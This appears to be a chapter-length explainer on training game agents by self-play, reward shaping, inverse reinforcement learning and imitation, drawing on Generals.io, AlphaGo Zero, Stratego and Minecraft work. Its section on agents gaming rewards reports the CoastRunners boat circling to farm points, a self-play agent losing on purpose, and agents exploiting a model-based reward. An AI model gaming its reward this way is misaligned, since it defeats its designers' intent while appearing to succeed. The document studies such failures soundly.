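Here $D$ is the value network's prediction error, so the last term trains that network. The middle term is the *entropy bonus*. Entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. For two actions, it is 0.69 at 50–50 and 0.06 at 99–1. Without the bonus, a policy that wins a few games with one plan may soon play nothing else and collect no data on the alternatives. The bonus's weight, $\alpha$, fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 over training, so the policy explored widely at first and became more decisive later.

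Straka and colleagues also trained on only the quarter of the moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many positions are already won or lost, and no move there changes the estimate much. Skipping these moves cut a round from about 20 seconds to 9. In a test of 20 shorter runs, those that dropped between a quarter and three quarters of the moves were on average 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than those that kept every move.

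### Why a random beginner learns nothing at first

An untrained policy moves at random. In full-size Generals.io, the two players' bases are at least 17 steps apart, and random play hardly ever captures one. The training program stops a game after 2,048 turns and gives both players a reward of 0. If every game ends that way, the value network learns to correctly predict 0 everywhere, so every advantage is zero. Only the entropy bonus still acts on the policy, and it favours random play.

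The odds of moving an army without a mistake shrink very quickly with distance. A player who picks the right direction one time in four gets two steps right once in 16 attempts, but 17 steps only once in about 17 billion. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a real game allows many routes and many attempts, but distance has a similar effect there.

The solution is a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that get harder. Straka and colleagues began with bases only two to six steps apart, where even random moves sometimes end in a capture. From these captures, the policy could learn that taking the base wins, and the value network could learn that an army next to the enemy base is a good sign. The distance grew over four more stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The policy moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent making random moves.

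How soon a run starts to improve depends partly on chance. In one set of five runs that differed only in their random numbers, two stayed on an early plateau for 16 and 20 hours before improving.

*Learning to Play*, a textbook on learning programs for board games, explains that self-play also provides its own curriculum (Plaat, 2026). The opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so a beginner plays a beginner and the games get harder as both improve. Every game that reaches a result has a winner and a loser to learn from. Go games reach a result even when the moves are random, because the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A Go program can therefore start from scratch without the shortened games that Generals.io required.

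### Go in 2017: human moves against self-play

DeepMind's work on Go provides the classic comparison of the two ways of learning. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had started by copying human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero did not use PPO. Its improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead that explores many continuations and spends most effort on the promising ones. One network guided the search with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. For each move in training, the search ran 1,600 simulations, and its choice was usually better than the network's first guess. Training then moved the network towards the search's choice by minimising

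$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the game's result and $v$ the network's prediction of it, $q(a)$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's. The second part is the loss from behavioural cloning, with the search in the place of the human player. AlphaGo Zero in effect imitated a stronger player, made up of itself and the search, and that player got better each time the network did.

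AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself per round. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

DeepMind also trained a network of similar design on expert games from an online Go server and let it use the same search. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, recounts the results:

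| Test | Network trained on expert games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Ahead at first, levelled off at about 3,500 Elo after 40 hours | Ahead after about 20 hours, reached over 4,000 Elo |
| Predicting who won a professional game | Ahead at first | Ahead after about 15 hours |
| Predicting the expert's next move | Ahead throughout | Behind throughout |

The blogger Gavin reads DeepMind's published chart as showing that AlphaGo Zero's network picked the professional's move at most about half the time. AlphaGo's earlier network, trained on human games, matched 57% of moves, though on a different set of games. The network that matched people better was the weaker player, so accuracy at predicting human moves stops being a useful measure of strength once a program plays better than people. A position can have several equally good moves, so these figures don't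 support Gavin's further inference that experts choose a worse move at least half the time.

The comparison is cleaner than most because it held the search and the network design roughly constant. Copying human games still produced a strong player. DeepMind's rating chart puts the human-trained network's final level at about that of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, so copying combined with search was already enough to match a champion. The human-trained network also had a fixed supply of games, while self-play kept producing new and better ones.

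Search accounts for much of the playing strength in both cases. Klein reports that a larger AlphaGo Zero network reached 5,185 Elo with search but only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching.

AlphaGo Zero trained in days, while the original AlphaGo took weeks or months. Plaat attributes this speed to the way self-play games progress from easy to hard. That is plausible, but DeepMind also made other changes, and according to Klein, a newer type of network seems to have brought much of the improvement.

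### Generals.io: plain self-play, no search

AlphaGo Zero's method relies on both players seeing the whole board. Generals.io hides most of the board, and many earlier systems for such games used human data, hand-made intermediate rewards or a pool of past opponents. Straka and colleagues used none of these, and their agent does not look ahead when it plays.

To help the agent remember, its input includes, besides the current view, every base and mountain it has seen, the last known size of each enemy army and how long ago that army was seen, and the opponent's total land and army over the past 512 turns.

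For real games, the researchers also replaced the newest network weights with a running average over roughly the last 1,000 rounds, which required almost no extra computation. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was stronger than the newest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suggest that averaging keeps skills against older opponents that the newest policy has started to lose.

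In its two months at the top of the public ladder, a frozen copy of the agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. The researchers extended the records against the two highest-rated human players by more than three months, to 20 September 2026, which added 15 games:

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

The first record leaves no real doubt that the agent was stronger than its opponent. The second is weaker evidence, since an evenly matched player would do at least as well about 3% of the time. The agent also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 program by Straka and Schmid, whose training had started from human games, and lost the other to a connection failure.

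Confidence in the agent's ladder position depends on the rating method. When the researchers recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the two months, the agent came first under every setting. The chance that another player was at least as strong was 0.3% with slow-moving ratings, which reflect a long record, and 25% with fast-moving ratings, which reflect only the last ten or so games. The agent's direct results against the best players are therefore stronger evidence than its ladder position.

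The agent also seems to have learned to work out where the enemy base could be, although nobody labelled the base's position for it. The agent is a transformer, a type of network whose *attention heads* control how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. One of its 56 heads concentrated on the likely position of the base. After the first contact with the enemy, but before the base was visible, this head focused most strongly on the correct three-by-three block of cells in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The researchers did not test whether the agent's moves depend on this head.

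### Stratego: self-play with search and hidden pieces

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. A large industrial project had failed to reach the level of the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that surpassed that level without using any human games.

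Hidden information can make self-play cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, paper scores best against a policy that favours rock, so self-play moves the policy towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each step improves its results against the latest opponent, but the policy makes no overall progress.

Ataraxos reduces this motion in two ways. An extra term in the loss pulls the policy for moves towards random play, and other terms limit the size of each update. The pull is strong and the updates are large early in training, and both shrink together later. Sokota and colleagues found that when the pull weakened too fast, the policy improved quickly at first but then lost its variety, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Weakening the pull too slowly left the policy underdeveloped.

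Two networks learn at the same time, one to arrange the pieces and one to move them. A third, the belief network, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Its training data is free, because in self-play the program can look up the true answer. When Ataraxos plays, it chooses each move in four steps:

1. The belief network generates many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces that fit what has happened so far.
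2. For each possible move, the program plays on from these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides.
3. The value network scores the positions reached, and the program averages the scores for each move.
4. The program updates its policy once more, for this decision only, and draws a move from the result.

In its main match it looked 40 moves ahead in 1,000 simulated continuations, which took about 1.3 seconds per move.

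Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion whom a long-time competitor calls the best player ever. The 20 games were spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He could study the program for weaknesses, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. At the 2025 Stratego World Championship, it then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

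This is a wide margin for a game in which even top players must take risks on hidden pieces. The match is weaker evidence about exploitability, because a person with 20 games can search for flaws much less thoroughly than a trained challenger can. Ataraxos may also be weaker against opponents who play unusually, because its belief network learns from self-play games and its search assumes that the opponent will continue as Ataraxos would. The researchers made the belief network less sensitive to unusual play by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

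The same techniques worked in other games with hidden information. In Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side, the program played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players and won them all. Sokota and colleagues also set new records in Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

### What self-play needs

Self-play requires a very large number of games, so the simulator has to be fast. The Generals.io agent trained on roughly 40 billion turns, which would take more than 600 years at the website's pace of two turns a second. Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator that can run up to 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU. On the same CPUs, it was about 78 times as fast as their earlier simulator. AlphaGo Zero and Ataraxos also need a simulator while they play, because their search works out what each move would lead to.

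The simulator also has to be accurate, or the agent becomes good at a slightly different game. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked human games, with 6.3 million moves, and comparing every cell of the board after every turn with the website's game engine. They found no differences during play. This was possible because Generals.io has simple rules and public replays. Most commercial video games run at about human playing speed, and outsiders cannot easily copy the code that contains their rules. Imitation needs no simulator for training, which is why NitroGen could learn from footage of more than 1,000 such games.

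Training can be hard to get right even with a good simulator. Plaat notes that AlphaGo Zero's many settings are public but the reasons for them often are not, and that teams trying to reproduce its results spent much of their time on tuning.

Finally, the program needs a result that it can score. In Generals.io, Go and Stratego, the rules determine the winner. Minecraft has no rule for judging whether a player has built an attractive house, so somebody would have to invent a score before reinforcement learning could start.

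## Choosing the reward

In most competitive games, the obvious reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing. This matches the designer's aim, but it is a *sparse reward*, meaning the agent rarely receives it. In Generals.io self-play, the agent gets one reward at the end of a game that lasts hundreds of turns. Designers can speed up learning with *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way, for example for gaining land, but the agent may then learn to collect those rewards instead of winning.

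Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player that earns one reward for scoring and another for getting the ball. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point and each touch of the ball 0.1. A robot that touches the ball twice and scores earns 1.2 points, while one that taps it 30 times and never shoots earns 3. Tapping is the better policy under these rewards, so a good learning algorithm will find it.

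In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, adding an extra reward that seemed reasonable. The cyclist instead learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward on every lap. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), the breakthrough came a year later, when Ng, Harada and Russell published a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

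The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising the state is. For each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the agent then receives its normal reward plus the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount as in the agent's value. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and leaving it again costs the same amount, apart from the discount. If the robot's potential is 0.1 when it has the ball and 0 otherwise, getting the ball earns 0.1 and losing it costs 0.1. Thirty taps in a row then earn nothing.

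To prove that this is safe in general, take any game that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ with rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$, and let $U$ be its total discounted reward. With the bonuses, the total becomes

$$U_\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \bigl( r_t + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \bigr) = U + \gamma^N \phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes. The step into a state adds its potential and the step out of it subtracts the same amount, so every potential cancels except those of the first and last states. If the last state has a potential of zero, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains. Averaging over all the games that a policy might produce gives

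$$V_\phi^{\pi}(s_0) = V^{\pi}(s_0) - \phi(s_0)$$

No policy can affect the starting state, so the bonus lowers every policy's value by the same amount. The ranking of the policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same. This is also true from any other state.

The final state must have zero potential, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with zero potential and no discount, the shaped agent receives 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second, so it prefers the worthless one. If both final potentials are set to zero, the totals become 100 and 0, and the agent chooses correctly. The same rule applies to games cut off at a time limit.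 The state where play stops must count as having zero potential, even if it keeps its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another game.

### The same result with several players

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proof to games. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, the telescoping sum applies to the remaining player as before, so the bonus doesn't change that player's best response. In a Nash equilibrium every player's policy is a best response to the others, so the equilibria don't change either, whether one player receives bonuses or all of them do. Grześ reports that Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result, and also proved that only potential-based bonuses can guarantee it.

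A game can have several equilibria, though, and the bonus can affect which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small cooperative game. One agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, the reward is 10 if the two agents pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. Pairs of Q-learners played 100,000 episodes in each of 100 runs.

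| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, worth 10, in 72% of cases |
| Potential-based, favouring a match | The best outcome every time |
| Potential-based, favouring a mismatch | The safe option, worth 9 |
| Not potential-based, favouring a mismatch | Mismatching |

In the last row, agents received an extra 30 for reaching the mismatch, which raised its reward from -10 to 20, twice that of a match. The potential-based version also pushed the agents towards the mismatch, but they never settled there because it isn't an equilibrium. They ended up at the worse of the game's real equilibria. Which equilibrium agents reach matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same value.

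Devlin and Kudenko also extended an earlier result by Wiewiora that explains why potentials affect learning. A Q-learner that receives the bonus behaves exactly like one that receives no bonus but starts with $\phi(s)$ added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the values, which speeds up learning if it is good and has to be unlearned if it is bad.

### Shaping in Generals.io

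The Generals.io agent that Straka and Schmid built in 2025 used the potential

$$\phi = \frac{0.3\log(l/l') + 0.3\log(a/a') + 0.4\log(c/c')}{\log M}$$

Here $l$, $a$ and $c$ are the agent's land, army and castles, $l'$, $a'$ and $c'$ are the enemy's, and $M$ is a maximum ratio, which scales each logarithm to between −1 and 1.

Castles are cells that produce new army units, and capturing a neutral one takes 40 to 50 units. The logarithm makes the potential symmetric. Having twice as much land as the enemy and having half as much give opposite values, so a bonus for one player is an equal penalty for the other.

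The example below follows an agent that loses a game. The positions, the maximum ratio of 10 and the lack of a discount are assumptions.

| Event | Land (agent–enemy) | Army | Castles | Potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even position | 60–60 | 150–150 | 1–1 | 0 | |
| Agent captures a neutral castle for 45 units | 61–60 | 105–150 | 2–1 | 0.076 | +0.076 |
| Enemy takes that castle | 60–61 | 100–145 | 1–2 | −0.171 | −0.247 |
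| Enemy captures the agent's base | | | | 0 | +0.171 |

After the capture, the potential is 0.002 for land, −0.046 for army and +0.120 for castles, or 0.076 in all. The three bonuses add up to zero, so the agent's total reward is still −1. They help because the agent gets a signal about the castle immediately, instead of only one number at the end that covers every move in the game.

In their 2026 experiments, Straka and colleagues used a different potential, which left out castles and scored army and land on steeper scales:

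$$\Phi(s) = 0.3\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}, -1, 1\right) + 0.3\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}, -1, 1\right)$$

The constants here are the published ones. With this potential, the same capture earns −0.209, because the army has shrunk and the castle counts as only one cell of land. So the two formulas give the same move rewards of opposite sign, but neither changes the best policy. With the later formula, the learner has to find out from experience that a castle eventually replaces the units lost in capturing it, which takes about 90 turns at one unit every other turn.

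### What the Generals.io experiments found

Straka and Schmid added reward shaping because self-play without it quickly settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced defenders could hold off. The agent trained with shaping built up its advantages and took fewer unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent trained without it.

Shaping helped less against a third opponent, the behavioural clone from which both agents had started. The unshaped agent beat the clone in 68.8% of games, and the shaped agent beat it in 73.6%. The advantage from shaping was about 160 Elo points in the direct match but only about 40 against the clone. Much of the benefit probably came from being able to counter one particular aggressive style.

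Straka and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026, comparing four runs with a shaped reward to four otherwise identical runs with only the win/loss reward. The shaped runs were behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of head-to-head games. After 48 hours the average lead had shrunk to about 90 points. Two of the four pairs were level, and in the other two the shaped run led by 152 and 219 points.

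The final agent topped the public ladder without shaping, after training on roughly ten times as much play as these runs, so shaping was unnecessary at that scale. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent on that much play, so it is unknown whether one would have been stronger. The designers also helped the agent learn from the sparse reward by using a curriculum that began with the two bases close together.

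### OpenAI Five's hand-built reward

Shaping was standard in the large projects of the 2010s. OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, learned by self-play with what Straka and colleagues call dense hand-designed rewards. Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five heroes that usually lasts over half an hour. OpenAI's designers gave points for winning, earning gold and experience, and destroying buildings, and took points away for dying. Each value reflected the designers' judgement about the game. For example, they gave killing an enemy hero a small negative value of its own because a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience.

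The designers subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that a gain for both sides counted for nothing. They also scaled down rewards as a game went on, because heroes earn faster later. Finally, they had to divide the credit within a team, which they did with a setting that they named "team spirit":

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reward hero $i$ earned and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, that hero keeps the whole point at $\tau = 0$, while all five get 0.2 each at $\tau = 1$. Training began with a low $\tau$ so that each hero learned from its own actions, and $\tau$ was raised later to favour teamwork.

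These rewards were not potential-based, so the theorem did not guarantee that they would leave the optimal strategy unchanged. The team relied instead on its knowledge of the game and on results. In 2018, OpenAI also tried rewarding only wins and losses in the simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2. Training was about ten times slower, but the agent still reached the level of semi-professional players.

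### When agents game the reward

A well-known case of a misleading reward comes from another OpenAI experiment, published in 2016. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the course. An agent that OpenAI trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

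The designers in that case had reused a score meant for people, who usually also want to finish the race. But a pure win/loss reward can fail too, if the training setup is flawed. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for Pokémon battles, in which each player brings a team of six creatures with different strengths. Their software has an option to rule out mirror matches, in which both sides have the same team. With that option on, an agent could learn to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other.

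Self-play can leave a policy playing badly with a weak team. The policy plays both sides, so each game gives it +1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side, which sum to zero however badly one side plays. Once it loses every game with the weak team, small improvements with that team don't change the result, so training has nothing to reinforce. In a mirror match, both sides have the weak team and one has to win, so better play with it can affect the result again.

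These failures look alike because in each the reward goes up while the play gets worse by the designer's standards. They needed different fixes, a new reward for the CoastRunners agent and different games for the Pokémon agent.

### Games without a ready-made reward

Most commercial video games don't provide even a flawed score to use as a reward. The training program has to compute the reward automatically, after every step or at least at the end of every game, using information such as the player's health or whether a quest is complete. Commercial games show this information on the screen but rarely make it available to other software. An engineer has to find a way to extract it for each game, and an update to the game can break that method. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Player-1* that writing such rewards for many commercial games is difficult to scale, and instead built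 sixteen simple games whose scores they could compute exactly. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses a general-purpose model, Gemini, to provide rewards. This avoids programming a reward for each game, but agents can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

Even developers with full access to a game can struggle to write a good reward. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022), a study at the games company Electronic Arts, compared three ways of training an agent to test game levels. One agent copied a human, who could take over and correct it, as in DAgger. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with a simple reward and one with a reward that experts had tuned to lead the agent through a series of smaller goals. The table gives each agent's success rate and training time, averaged over five runs.

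| Level | Imitation | RL, simple reward | RL, tuned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door with a button | 95%, 0.02 hours | 91%, 5.0 hours | 95%, 4.5 hours |
| Ride an elevator, create a bridge, shoot through a wall | 90%, 0.06 hours | 0%, 18.2 hours | 92%, 13.6 hours |
| Cross a city that keeps changing | 81%, 0.22 hours | 0%, 16.5 hours | 86%, 4.1 hours |

In the paper's text, the simple reward is given for getting closer to the goal, but in the caption to its results, it is described as sparse. Either kind would explain the two zeros, since neither gives credit for pressing a button that creates a bridge. The tuned reward matched or slightly beat imitation on every level, but tuning it took many rounds, which the training times don't include. On the elevator level, an RL agent found its own route to the goal. This counted as a failure because the designers wanted to test a particular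 route, but it would have been useful for finding flaws in the level.

These levels had no opponents, so the study provides no evidence about competitive play. It does support the idea that showing an agent what to do can be much easier than writing a reward function.

### Working out the reward from the play

Demonstrations can also supply the reward itself. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recordings and looks for a reward under which the recorded play is the best possible. Training a policy on that reward then takes ordinary RL. If $V_r^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under the reward $r$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy, the condition on $r$ is

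$$V_r^{\pi_E}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_r^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Many rewards make the demonstrated policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because all policies are then equally good. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, and by the shaping theorem, neither does adding a potential-based bonus.

An influential method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 narrows the choice as follows:

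1. Describe each game with a few *features*, such as the number of coins collected and the time taken, and compute the demonstrators' averages.
2. Find the weights for these features under which the demonstrators beat every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy by RL on the weighted features, add it to the comparison and return to step 2. Stop when a policy's averages come close to the demonstrators'.

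Suppose an expert in a racing game collects 3 coins and finishes in 60 seconds, while a second policy collects 10 coins and finishes in 90 seconds. If the expert's play is better, saving 30 seconds must be worth more than 7 coins, so each second saved is worth more than 0.23 coins. A third policy collects no coins and finishes in 55 seconds. If the expert's play is also better than this, saving 5 seconds must be worth less than 3 coins, so each second saved is worth less than 0.6 coins. Any value between 0.23 and 0.6 coins per second is consistent with the expert's play.

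The uncertainty is harmless on this track but can change an agent's behaviour on another. If collecting a coin there takes a two-second detour, an agent that values a second at 0.3 coins will take the detour, and one that values a second at 0.55 coins will not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows which changes to a reward leave each kind of evidence unaffected, so designers can tell whether the remaining ambiguity matters for their purpose. Recordings from several tasks can reduce this ambiguity.

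Inferring a reward from demonstrations also assumes that the demonstrators are skilled. If an expert misses a coin by accident, the method treats the miss as a preference. In games with several players, researchers must also work out which player's reward explains which actions.

### Training against a judge

Inverse reinforcement learning is slow because it solves an RL problem for each candidate reward. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, updates the reward and the policy together. The reward comes from a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a situation-action pair came from the demonstrations rather than the learner.

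1. The current policy plays some games.
2. The discriminator trains to tell the policy's pairs from the demonstrators'.
3. The policy trains by RL, with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as the reward for each step.
4. The cycle repeats with the new policy.

Written as one objective, with $H$ for entropy and $\lambda$ for its weight, this is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

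The result depends on how often each pair occurs, a quantity that theorists call the *occupancy measure*:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The best possible discriminator outputs $\rho_{\pi_E} / (\rho_{\pi_E} + \rho_\pi)$. If the demonstrators make a move in some situation twice as often as the learner does, the output is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. If they make it half as often, the reward is 0.41. When the learner matches them everywhere and has nothing left to learn, the output is 1/2 and every step earns a reward of 0.69.

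Unlike a plain clone, the learner plays the game during training, so it can learn to return to familiar situations after a mistake. But it needs a simulator, and Sestini and colleagues cite a proof that in some domains adversarial methods generalise no better than cloning.

GAIL still requires some reward design. Its usual reward is positive at every step, so longer games earn more. An agent that copies a 60-step race perfectly earns about 42 points, while one that dawdles for 200 steps, with $D$ at only 0.25, earns about 58. Using $\log D$ as the reward makes every step's reward negative, which favours ending the game early. Engineers have to choose a formula, or correct for the effect by also scoring what happens after the game ends.

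A learner that matches only how often experts visit each state can still play badly. This matters when learning from ordinary gameplay videos, which show states but not button presses. Bergerault and colleagues constructed a two-player cooperative game in which the experts earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step. Another pair of policies visits every state exactly as often as the experts do but loses a point on every step.

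### Whether imitation avoids the choice

Bergerault and colleagues say that imitation avoids reward design, which is true of the training algorithm because it needs no score. But somebody has to decide whom to copy, and that decision affects the result much as a reward does.

Angliss and colleagues had more than 330,000 recorded Pokémon games and trained their clone only on players with a ladder rating of at least 1200. They call this "reward-filtered" cloning, and the name is accurate. A filter gives each recorded move a weight $w_i$ in the cloning loss:

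$$-\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A rating filter gives a weight of 1 to moves that pass and 0 to the rest. It is therefore a crude version of the advantage weights in reinforcement learning, and it treats all of a strong player's moves as equally good.

Filters can also have side effects. Straka and Schmid dropped every Generals.io game longer than 500 of the website's turns, because long games often involved strange behaviour, such as players refusing to finish off an opponent. This also removed long games in which both sides fought seriously, so the clone had fewer chances to learn patient play. Similarly, NitroGen's developers in effect rewarded activity when they filtered out idle footage.

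Exact copying is not always the goal. Sestini and colleagues asked 16 professional game designers to rate the qualities they wanted in a testing agent on a scale from 1 to 7. Exact imitation averaged 4.6, while exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs averaged 6.8. One designer objected that designers should not have to show the agent how to recover from each kind of mistake.

A bad filter for selecting demonstrations is usually less dangerous than a bad reward, because the clone can only learn recorded behaviour. If OpenAI had trained a clone on the highest-scoring human CoastRunners players, it would probably have finished the race, since few people would spend a whole race circling in a lagoon.

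## What each method costs

Imitation requires recordings of human play, while reinforcement learning requires a simulator and computing time. Which method costs less depends on the game and on how strong the program has to be.

### The parts of each bill

For imitation, the bill is roughly

$$C_{\text{imitation}} = h\,d + L + G\,p$$

where $h$ is the number of hours of recorded play, $d$ the price of an hour, $L$ the cost of cleaning and labelling the recordings, $G$ the number of GPU-hours of training, and $p$ the price of a GPU-hour. For reinforcement learning it is

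$$C_{\text{RL}} = S + k\,(N\,c + G\,p)$$

Here $S$ is the cost of building and checking the simulator, $N$ is the number of turns in one training run, and $c$ is the cost of playing a turn, including running the network to choose moves. $G$ now covers only the updates to the network. The factor $k$ is the number of full-length runs the project needs, including those for tuning the reward and other settings.

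Developers of a clone also repeat training runs, but they reuse the same recordings each time. An RL run with a new reward must generate new games, so $k$ multiplies everything except the simulator. For the Generals.io agent of 2026, Straka and colleagues list 672 GPU-hours for the final run and 2,878 for their tests of training schedules, move filtering and reward shaping, which makes $k$ about 5.3. Some of those tests were meant to explain the result, not produce it, but the list also leaves out earlier development runs.

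The estimates below set $p$ at about $2.60 per GPU-hour, based on the training of Ataraxos, a Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues. They put the training cost at under $8,000 at 2025 prices. The program trained on 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) for a week to learn to play, then on four for another four days to learn to guess hidden pieces. That is 3,072 GPU-hours at no more than about $2.60 each.

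### What demonstrations cost

If a game publishes its replays, $d$ is close to zero. Straka and Schmid downloaded their 347,000 Generals.io games from the website's public storage. Most raw recordings turn out to be unsuitable, though, and developers keep only a part of them:

| Recordings | Collected | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io replays | 347,000 games | 16,320 games | 5% |
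| Minecraft videos | 270,000 hours | 70,000 hours | 26% |
| Videos showing a gamepad | 71,000 hours | 40,000 hours | 55% |

Straka and Schmid kept one in every 21 recorded games, which mattered little because the recordings were free. If they had paid for them, each game they kept would have cost 21 times the price of a recorded game.

The Minecraft videos come from an OpenAI project described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). Many of the videos showed the player's face, a watermark or a different game mode. The researchers paid contractors to mark 8,800 images as usable or not, and trained a small model on these labels to filter the rest.

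The remaining videos still did not show what the player pressed.

### Labelling video with a small set of recordings

Baker and colleagues recovered the missing actions in four steps:

1. Contractors played Minecraft normally while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements.
2. The researchers used these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that watches a stretch of video and works out which action the player took at each moment.
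3. This model labelled every frame of the 70,000 hours.
4. A larger network then learned to play by ordinary behavioural cloning on the labelled video.

The method saves money because labelling is much easier than playing. The labeller estimates $p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$, the probability of the action at time $t$ given all $T$ frames of the clip. The clone has to estimate $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, using only the frames up to time $t$. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the labeller can identify the key press from that frame. The clone has to predict the key press without it, which is harder because the press depends on the player's plans. Baker and colleagues found that the labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone to reach the same accuracy.

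Their best labeller trained on 1,962 hours of contractor play. On recordings it had not seen, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and mouse movements with an R² of 0.97. To find out how much contractor play was needed, they also trained labellers on smaller sets, then trained a clone on each labeller's output. With under 10 hours of contractor play, the resulting clone never crafted anything. The gains from adding more play levelled off at about 100 hours.

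The necessary contractor data cost an estimated $2,000, or $20 an hour if it covered 100 hours. At that rate, paying people to record all 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million.

Training the network cost far more than the labelled data. It had half a billion parameters and trained for about nine days on 720 V100s, an older Nvidia GPU. That is about 155,000 GPU-hours, over 200 times as many as the 2026 Generals.io agent needed, though on slower chips. Even at 50 cents per GPU-hour, it would cost about $78,000. So imitation can take a lot of computing.

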